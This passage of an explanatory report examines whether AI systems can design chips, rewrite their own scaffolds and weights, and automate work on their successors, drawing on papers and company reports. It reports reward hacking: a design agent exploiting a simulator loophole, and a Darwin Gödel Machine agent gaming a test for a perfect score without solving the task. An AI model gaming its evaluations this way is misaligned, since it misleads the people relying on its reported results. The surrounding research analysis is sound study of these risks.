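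The choice of comparison core matters as much as the choice of programs. Architect Labs says it can't name the core for legal reasons. Hardwareluxx describes it as one that starts up to two instructions at once and keeps them in order. The fast cores in laptops and servers rearrange instructions to avoid waiting, and Architect Labs plans to compare Frostbite with those later. A server that built itself a Frostbite machine would also have to rewrite its software, because programs for other processors wouldn't run on Frostbite.

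Like VerCore, Frostbite exists only as a design. Its planned speed fell from 800 MHz in an early estimate to 500 MHz in the final layout, which is a good reason to wait for measurements from a manufactured chip before relying on Redwood's projections.

### Gains that disappear outside the simulator

A design agent can improve its score without improving the chip. ScienceToStartup quotes the abstract of a paper in which an agent found and exploited a loophole in a popular processor simulator. Researchers had written the simulator for people acting in good faith, not for an agent that would try anything to raise its score. The fixed server would face the same risk when it checked whether its successor was better, and it could end up paying for a chip that was faster only because of a bug in the simulator.

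When agents can't find an easy loophole, their results are mixed. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test published in July, had four agents design parts of a processor and compared each result with a standard design. One agent's design was 26% better than the standard one at keeping track of where jumps in a program lead. But all four agents' designs were 3–9% worse at choosing which data to keep in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor.

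More time and better feedback seem to help. *From Seed to BLOOM* (November 2026) reports that agents improved an out-of-order processor core, a faster kind that rearranges instructions, in under a month of running. They tested it in simulations on FPGAs, which are fast enough to run long programs, so a trick that works only on short ones is less likely to pass.

People usually still direct the search. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote all the changes to a processor's logic and ran the tests. A person set the goal at each stage, suggested directions such as letting the processor reorder its instructions, approved the work and decided when to stop. The rule for the fixed server requires the program to make the decisions, so by that rule the person did an important part of the design.

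### Has a factory made an AI-designed chip?

Factories have made several chips designed with AI, although the ones designed mostly by AI have been small or slow. In 2023, researchers led by Hammond Pearce designed the QTcore-C1 chip by talking to the language model GPT-4, which wrote the Verilog code. NYU Tandon, their engineering school, announced the finished chip as the first of its kind.

Chinese researchers instead built a system that worked out a processor's circuits from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without any human-written logic to start from. Fudzilla reports that the resulting chip, made with a 65-nanometre process, ran the Linux operating system at up to 300 MHz. It was about as fast as an Intel 486, a processor from around 1990. According to the paper's abstract, which Miscione quoted on a mailing list, the system reduced design time by a factor of about 1,000.

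*From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath et al., 2026) describes a contest in which students designed hardware by prompting language models. Of the 604 participants, 415 had never used Verilog. Only 22 of the 108 teams finished all four stages. The organisers sent two winning designs for fabrication, along with nine others that mentors and professional engineers had finalised. Writing the first version of a design was much easier than getting it through timing checks, security review and layout. Mirfasihi and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that a language model designed a correct chip by itself.

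*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project that came closer to letting agents do everything. Over five weeks, one researcher directed a small group of agents that produced software, mathematical proofs and a modest RISC-V processor. No person wrote any of the processor's logic. Part of the design came from code that a proof checker had verified, and agents wrote the rest directly.

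Hickey reserved irreversible acts, such as submissions and purchases, for himself. The agents had to prepare each one until it needed only a click, then stop. He took seven such steps and chose not to take five others. He also met with the agents about once a day to decide major design questions. The project shows that a person may need to contribute little labour, although the process still requires that person's approval.

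None of the three better-known designs had reached a factory by late November 2026. In June, The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reported that Architect Labs expected AI-generated designs to go to leading-edge factories within the year. In November, IT之家 reported that the company was still preparing Redwood for production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

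### The chips that AI companies use

Large companies use AI in a more limited way, but on chips that matter far more commercially. Google's AlphaChip arranges blocks of circuits on TPUs, the processors Google uses to train and run its AI models, but it doesn't invent the architecture or write the logic. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* says that AlphaChip had worked on three generations of TPU by 2024. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says that AI cut the time needed to arrange the blocks from months to hours. Sequoia has an interest in overstating the improvement because it has invested in a company founded by AlphaChip's creators. Speeding up this step also doesn't shorten the rest of the project.

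OpenAI gave AI a larger part in designing Jalapeño, its own accelerator. The company says that AI helped to explore designs, verify them and improve the circuits that do arithmetic, but it hasn't said that AI invented the architecture. Engineers went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. According to Tom's Hardware, AI-assisted versions of three arithmetic circuits beat human designs by 56%, 21% and 10%, while two larger units shrank by 10% and 8%.

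Nine months is far less than the usual 18 to 36, but nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI. A first chip for a single customer may also be simpler than one that has to run many customers' software.

Nvidia trains specialised models on its own past designs, documents and engineering notes, which no outside tool supplier can see. An outside agent would lack this advantage. Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026) reports that thousands of Nvidia engineers also use billions of hours of computing a year to verify designs. Cadence, one of the three main makers of chip-design software, now sells Nvidia an agent that can run hundreds of simulations for each engineer.

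Amazon's cloud division gives its agents similar inside knowledge. Kiro's *Bringing agentic AI to silicon development* explains that a language model can't infer how the division's in-house design software works, so its engineers wrote the model a detailed tutorial. They also built tools that search test logs millions of lines long and give the agent only the errors. A fixed server starting from nothing would have to rely on free design software, or persuade a company such as Cadence to sell it a licence.

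### Who would make it?

Once the server had a finished layout for an advanced chip, it could choose from only three large manufacturers: TSMC, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. They share their exact design rules only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, which the program's owner would have to do. They also tend to reserve capacity for customers who place huge orders.

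Most small buyers couldn't afford to have a chip made even if a factory agreed. The freelance work considered earlier might bring in about $97 per attempted project. At that rate, an agent would need more than 200,000 attempts to pay for a $20 million tape-out, not counting the cost of its own computing or the chips.

A shared run is far cheaper because several customers put small designs on the same masks and split the bill. The smallest designs can cost hundreds of dollars instead of millions. Hickey submitted his processor to one of these runs, which closed on 7 September 2026, and the organisers expect to deliver the chips about eight months later, on 12 May 2027. Advanced factories usually need three months or more to process a wafer, and packaging and testing add several weeks. A fault found at the end can mean repeating most of this work. Even if an agent could design a chip in hours,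 manufacturing and testing would take up most of each generation.

The cheap runs mostly use old processes. The student contest's designs went to a factory with SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, which was new around 2001. Hsu's five-step processor ran at 100 MHz under SkyWater's rules and at 1.5 GHz under the academic rules for 7 nanometres, with the same logic. The 100 MHz result may not have been the fastest possible on the older process, but the gap suggests how much a processor's speed depends on the factory's process. A server with a modest budget would get a much better computer by buying a standard processor than by having its own design made on an old process.

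Some suppliers further up the chain have no substitute. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers of advanced chips. Each costs roughly $200 million or more, and ASML buys the mirrors for them from one German company, Zeiss. Almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that large AI chips need comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The server wouldn't deal with most of these companies directly, but it would wait longer and pay more whenever one of them couldn't meet demand.

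### Designing the board instead

A cheaper option is to buy standard chips and design the circuit board that connects them. The board determines how much memory a computer has, how its processors communicate and how well they stay cool, so a better board can improve the computer without a new processor.

AI can already do much of this. The company Quilter used its software to lay out the boards for an 843-part Linux computer, which started on the first try. VentureBeat reports that the time from circuit diagram to finished boards fell from a typical 11 weeks to one. Quilter's AI tries enormous numbers of arrangements and uses the laws of physics to score them on things like whether a signal will arrive cleanly or a part will overheat. It doesn't learn from human layouts.

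An engineer first has to provide the circuit diagram, which lists the parts and shows how they connect. According to EMSNow, the engineer then picks one of the layouts the software proposes, reviews it and tidies it up. An agent might take over these jobs, since a circuit diagram is closer to the kind of text language models handle well. But it would still need a way to find out why a board had failed, which often means touching the board with a probe.

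### Who puts it together?

Machines already do the most delicate part of computer assembly, which is placing thousands of tiny components on circuit boards and soldering them. Factories have worked this way for decades, with few people involved. The server could send its board files to one of the many companies that do this for small orders.

People do more of the work once the boards are ready. They put boards into cases, fit memory and fans, and plug in cables. Cables are hard for robots to handle because they bend differently every time, whereas a component on a reel always arrives in the same position. In Chirikjian's terms, the reel has removed nearly all of the disorder. Foxconn, which assembles many AI servers for Nvidia, announced in 2025 that it would use humanoid robots at its factory in Houston. Foxconn evidently expects robots to do some of these jobs, but its plan doesn't show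 how many workers they can replace.

Robots have long fetched tapes in data-centre storage libraries, where every tape has the same shape and its own slot. Ordinary racks are much less orderly. An Nvidia rack with 72 AI chips weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so installing it takes lifting equipment, electricians and people who can connect pipes without leaks. Technicians also replace most failed parts, often after software identifies which machine to open.

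The fixed server can have new hardware installed without robots. Many data centres rent out space and, for an hourly fee, will have a technician unpack a customer's computer, mount it in a rack and connect it. This service, known as "remote hands", exists because customers are often in another city. The technician follows written instructions and has no reason to care whether a person or a program wrote them, as long as the customer's account is in order.

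## Can a program improve its own code and weights?

Software is the easiest place for a machine to begin improving itself, because a program can change its own software and test the result within minutes, without a factory or a technician.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into changes to the scaffold and changes to the model. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to undo. Model changes take longer, but the gains can carry over to many kinds of task.

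### What a program can change

An agent can rewrite its scaffold, for instance by giving itself a better tool for editing files. This works even if the model runs on another company's computers.

An agent can also write or collect *training data*, the examples from which a model learns. The data have no effect until someone retrains the model on them. Retraining adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the model's output gets closer to the examples. The agent influences what the model learns, but a standard mathematical procedure calculates the new weights.

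The most direct method is to open the file of weights and overwrite some of the numbers. This is difficult because a model has billions of weights and the file contains no description of what any of them does. Like retraining, this method requires access to the weights.

All these methods can use the same loop:

1. Propose a change.
2. Make the change in a copy.
3. Test the copy.
4. Keep it or discard it.
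5. Start again from the new version.

Luminal's "seed AI" works like this. Without the last step, the original program makes every change, and its skill at making changes never improves.

Testing has long been the weak point of self-improving programs. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could create and modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues point out that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and throw out unproductive rules.

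### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own scaffold (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

The experiments began with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The main benchmark was SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, with hidden tests that check whether each fix works. In separate runs, the model o3-mini did exercises from Polyglot, a set that covers several programming languages.

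The system produced 80 new agents in each run, all in the same way:

1. It picked a parent from an *archive* of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement.
3. The parent made this improvement to its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it moved on to a larger set, and the strongest agents attempted up to 200.
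5. The child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it had scored lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, only about half of the children could still edit code. The others had damaged that ability, which they needed to make further changes.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent was proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*score* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *children*),

where *score* is the share of tasks it solved and *children* is the number of working children it already had. An agent that solved 50% of tasks and had four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved only 30% but had no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system would pick it slightly more often. The rule favours good agents while still giving neglected ones a chance.

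The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Its improvements were the kind a human programmer might make. It could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, and it made several attempts at each task before a model chose the best one. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a system that discarded every child that scored worse would have lost this line of descent.

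Zhang and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see which mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

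Scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot when the first agent made every change. So more than half of the full system's gain didn't depend on recursion, in which improved agents make the next improvements. The other 10 or 11 points are the evidence that recursion helped. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference on Polyglot, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

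The agents never changed their models' weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark. People wrote o1's instructions, which explained how the agent's code was organised and warned against certain programming mistakes.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. If an agent earned $97 per attempted freelance project, as estimated earlier, it would have to attempt about 230 projects to pay for the run.

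*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to make changes.

### Do the gains carry over?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent outperformed the first agent with a newer model and on another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the first solved 19.0%. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 28.9% and the first scored 14.2%.

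The best Polyglot agent was less adaptable. It scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, its advantage almost disappeared when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini, where it scored 33.3% and the original scored 32.0%.

Those figures also show how much performance depends on the weights. Switching the first agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%. Rewriting the scaffold 80 times while keeping o3-mini raised the score to 30.7%. An agent that could afford a better model might therefore gain as much from switching to it as from two weeks of self-improvement.

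The 30.7% comes from the full Polyglot benchmark. The same agent had scored 38.0% on the 50-task sample that guided the search. Some drop is likely whenever a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. A program that measured its progress by the 38.0% score would overestimate that progress by almost half.

### Writing its own lessons

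SEAL, a system from MIT, lets a model write the data for its own retraining. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model with seven billion weights a short passage and asked it to list the passage's implications. They retrained the model on the passage and this list, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again.

The model also learned to write better lists. It wrote several for each passage, and the researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each list and tested it. They then trained the model to write more lists like those that had helped most.

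Before any retraining, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Retraining on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's first lists raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write lists, the model reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with lists from the much larger GPT-4.1. Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains.

With SEAL, the model's answers about earlier passages also got gradually worse as it learned new ones. This is a serious fault in a machine meant to improve over many generations, since later updates can undo earlier improvements.

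The training procedure stayed fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a "self-edit" could in principle be any code, including code that changes the scaffold. SEAL restricts self-edits to training data and settings because the full range of possible edits would be very hard to search and test.

The benchmark *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can choose good training data over five rounds. Agents had to improve small models in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at the same time. In each round, the agent searched a public library for data, had the model retrained, and studied the results. The researchers kept a second set of tests hidden until the end.

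The best combination, Claude Code running Opus 5, raised the hidden scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Another agent gained 0.6 points, and a third lost 0.3. The averages combine gains and losses. For one model, Claude Code's data raised the programming score by 6.9 points but lowered the mathematics score by 4.4.

In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the agent's own test scores peaked before the last round. More rounds often made the model worse, so an agent needs to stop at the right point and keep the best version. The agents trained other, much smaller models and stayed the same, so strictly speaking none of this was self-improvement.

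### Changing the numbers directly

In November 2026, a model improved itself by editing its own weights without retraining. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3.5. In each session, the model received its marked answers to practice maths problems and a workspace where it could write code to read and change a copy of its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited copy with the original. The workspace blocked the usual training methods.

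The model often worked out the right answer but then failed to stop. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached its length limit. It compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, then tried edits that might help it finish.

If the model selected an edit to keep, the researchers' software tested it on 256 reserved practice problems. The model then either submitted the edit or withdrew it. It submitted one edit in each of three sessions and withdrew in the other five, in three cases because every edit it tried had already failed its own tests. The researchers then evaluated the submitted edits on 490 problems that were new to the model.

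| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large change to a timing setting in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Weights changed along one direction in the last layer | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Small change to the timing setting in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The edit from session 8 raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% and reduced the share of answers that ran out of space from 33.6% to 26.1%. This suggests the model mainly got better at finishing its answers rather than at mathematics.

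The final test did not distinguish the best edit from the worst. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 each gained 2.5 points on the reserved problems, but one turned out to be nearly useless and the other was the best. This may be partly because the reserved problems allowed only a quarter as much space for each answer. A program that kept the highest-scoring edit on that test would have chosen the one from session 2.

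Every session began with the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use got better each time it submitted an edit, but the three gains came from separate attempts at the same job, and three unequal results would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. The experiment demonstrates self-improvement but not recursive self-improvement, which would require the edited model to make the next edit.

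Smaller versions of the model did much worse. The version with two billion weights made no edit, while those with four and nine billion added random noise to their weights, which broke them. The nine-billion version submitted its edit anyway, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Perhaps only a fairly capable model can edit itself safely, although four models from one family are too few to establish a rule.

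In another experiment, the researchers overwrote a small part of a copy of the model with noise, so that the copy could solve nothing. The 27-billion-parameter version found the damaged part and limited the extreme values there, but it also did the same to 19 healthy parts. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged copy. Repairing only the damaged part would have raised it to 55.0%.

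Earlier that month, an MIT group had used a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, to edit a weaker one. Changing 0.016% of the smaller model's weights raised the smaller model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). This gain is much larger, but GPT-6 Astra itself did not improve, so it would have been no better at making the next edit.

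The small model also had an obvious fault, since it often got stuck repeating itself. GPT-6 Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that rarely gets stuck this way. In both projects, direct editing worked when there was one specific fault to remove. There is much less evidence that direct editing can teach a model something new.

### Why the gains shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a general explanation for why these loops level off. Suppose a program starts with a score of *V*₀, and that no change within its reach can take it above *B*. If the gain in each round is *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, then

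*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀.

A program that starts at 20% and can reach at most 60% has 40 points to gain. It could keep improving forever if each gain were half the last, such as 20 points, then 10, then 5. But it could not gain even one point per round for more than 40 rounds.

Under a result called the "stationarity dichotomy", a program's gains must shrink towards zero if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed and quality has a maximum within that set. To keep improving at a steady rate, the program has to keep reaching new kinds of change. Even that doesn't guarantee steady improvement, because the new changes may be worth less and less.

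Gains on any test with a maximum score must eventually shrink. No program can score more than 100% on SWE-bench, for example, even if it keeps getting better at programming. If scores level off, the program may have stopped improving, or the test may have no difficult questions left.

A program might become more capable without changing its weights. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and keep it for later rounds. It could then check repairs that it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the weights still set a final limit, however good the tools become.

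Running more copies of the agent has limited benefit. If a program picks the best answer from several agents, it reaches the best agent's limit sooner but does not exceed it. A vote among the agents could outperform the best one if most of them succeed at each task. But in the paper's experiments, on 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the 30 agents failed.

The measured gains do shrink. Agents had four rounds to repair each of 55 software faults, and the stronger model's average score rose by 15.6 points in the second round, 6.8 in the third and 2.9 in the fourth. These agents were revising their repairs rather than their own code. The scores also make the slowdown look larger than it is, because solved tasks can't improve further and the remaining tasks are the hardest.

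The team also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. Code changes usually got smaller as a session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed the same pattern, and nobody supposes that those programmers had a fixed set of possible changes. They may have made the big changes first and the small corrections afterwards. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore accept that their data do not establish why the gains shrink.

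One proposed experiment could help settle whether a program can extend its own reach without changing its weights, but its proposers have not run it. Researchers would keep the model fixed and give it progressively better scaffolds: first no tools, then the ability to run tests, then to search code, and finally to write tools and keep them. If the model only solved the same tasks sooner with better scaffolds, the set of tasks it could solve would not have grown. If it kept solving new tasks with the last scaffold as the run continued, the program would have extended its own reach with fixed weights.

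### Who sets the test?

Tests are expensive, and a program that practises on the same test for long enough may learn that test's peculiarities. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid using task scores inside the improvement loop. In their system, ELITE, an agent reads its own code, suggests several improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent version. The agent then compares the results and combines the parts that seem to work well together.

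On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% on the same tasks, a difference of less than one task, but took almost nine times as long. So a good model can often recognise a useful change by reading the code.

The loop still needs some test. ELITE automatically checks that each new agent starts, has the necessary parts and can use its tools. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed these checks. They also needed the SWE-bench Pro benchmark to find out that the final agent was better. An agent relying only on its own reading could have made the same changes, but it would not have known how much they helped.

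The program could also write the test. SEAL needs a set of questions and answers for every passage, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could draft its own while the passage is still in its context. Ren, Rong and colleagues mention RQGM, a system that changes its evaluation criteria during the search. A program that wrote good tests could practise on any subject without waiting for people to supply questions.

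A program that writes its own lessons and tests can put the same mistake in both. Suppose a model misreads a data sheet and concludes that a processor needs 12 volts when it needs 1.2. It writes a lesson with the wrong figure, retrains on it, and then writes a test question whose expected answer is 12. Its score goes up even though it has become more confident about something false. A program can also raise its score, even unintentionally, by setting easier questions.

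A program can game an outside test too. In a side experiment, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

The best tests are therefore ones that the program can't change or easily cheat. A compiler, for example, will reject code with a syntax error even if the program rated that code highly, but it can't determine whether the code is useful. The fixed server's income is a broader outside test. Hearn's self-owning taxi used the same idea, comparing its takings with old and new software.

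Income is a slow way to measure small improvements. If clients accept 16% of an agent's freelance work and an update raises the true rate to 18%, the agent would have to attempt about 5,500 projects with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. A benchmark can produce a result overnight, so even a program that depended on its earnings would probably use one to choose most of its changes.

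## How much of the next AI model do today's models build?

The self-editing programs in the last section changed a scaffold, some training data or a small part of a model's weights, but none of them built a new model to replace the one it ran on. AI companies build new models, often several a year, and now give much of this work to their existing models.

According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers think this looks like the start of the feedback loop that Good imagined in the 1960s. Others see researchers using better tools in a process that people still run. Which description fits better depends on what the companies delegate.

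### The jobs in building a model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time. Building one takes at least eight kinds of work. Anthropic has published the most detail about who does each kind, and most of the table's last column comes from its *When AI builds itself*.

| Job | What it involves | What Anthropic gives to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Deciding what the model should do well and what to spend | Very little, since people choose the goals |
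| Ideas | Thinking of better designs and training methods | Some, within problems that people have chosen |
| Code | Writing the programs that train, run and test models | Most of the writing and part of the review |
| Data | Collecting, writing and filtering examples | Anthropic gives no separate figure |
| Experiments | Trying out ideas, usually on smaller models | Much of the work, once the goal is clear |
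| Main training run | Weeks or months of computing on thousands of chips | Finding faults, while people oversee the run |
| Evaluation | Testing what the model can do and whether it is safe | Some of the grading |
| Release | Deciding whether and when to offer the model | Nothing, as far as Anthropic reports |

Claude can now take a vague engineering problem and work out its own method. In one incident, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days.

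The company says that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, in engineering as well as in research.

### Counting lines of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits.

The share of code that AI writes depends on which code one counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* later estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines. The share was probably closer to 90% counting all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts.

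The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude had written exactly 80% of that, the other 20% would be 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much as the typical engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did then, so Claude's real share is probably higher. Anthropic agrees that its figure is conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code generated by other software.

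Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in progress. Code can be longer than it needs to be, and some of it does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But without Claude, Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on it, so the company didn't really save four years of work.

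Coding is also only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how much eight times as much code increases a researcher's total output. In every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

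An invented example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose that research output is

*code*^(1/3) × *other work*^(2/3),

and that the other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has only quadrupled, and research output rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026 about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean the model was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.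 Redwood considered this very unlikely.

People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Here, "leads" means something more modest than being in charge.

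According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

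A researcher might want to know why a new model has got worse at arithmetic. Claude is collaborating if the researcher specifies each test and Claude runs it, and leading if Claude plans the tests, runs them and finds the cause while the researcher monitors it. In both cases, the researcher chose the question. Anthropic found no work at AL5, where Claude would notice the problem itself, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use.

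The 26% is for August, and the March figure was 1%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. More than 90% of the work in August, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above. So Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work, and less than a tenth involved little or no AI. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

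Anthropic built the index, which is a prototype, from records such as office chat messages. These probably capture bug fixes better than decisions made in conversation, which could make AI's share look too large. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to publish impressive numbers, because it is preparing to list its shares, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the company's account of AI-driven productivity. Still, if the method stayed the same, a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is too large to attribute to flaws in the records.

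Comparison with other companies is difficult. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, notes that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code. But the industry does not systematically report how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. The last figure would be especially useful here, because a model can write all the code for an idea that came from a person.

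OpenAI aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that could advance both deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company is "making strong progress" toward this goal.

### Good at experiments, weaker at choosing them

Claude does best when the goal is fixed and a computer can measure the result. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what the code does. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so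 a similar speedup is unlikely in a real training run.

In another project, Claude agents also had to invent the experiments. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

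The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. This is a serious limitation for building better frontier models, because methods that work on a small model have to keep working on a large one.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose the better of the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual next step. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%.

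However, Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice was poor. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that replaced the researcher would need to preserve the good decisions as well as improve the bad ones. The comparison between models is more informative because each was tested on the same moments, and the newer one did better.

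Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, because big ideas, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people only choose directions, each can oversee far more work than before.

That seems to explain why the work is speeding up, but it explains less convincingly how a model could do without people. Somebody still has to choose among even small steps, and Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue. Experiments used to be slow to write, which helped limit how many of them people attempted. Claude can now write them quickly, so the choice of which to run matters more.

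### Research without an answer sheet

A fixed score makes mistakes easy to find. When an agent tries to speed up code, timing the code shows at once whether the attempt worked. Much of research has no such measure, so somebody has to judge whether the result is good.

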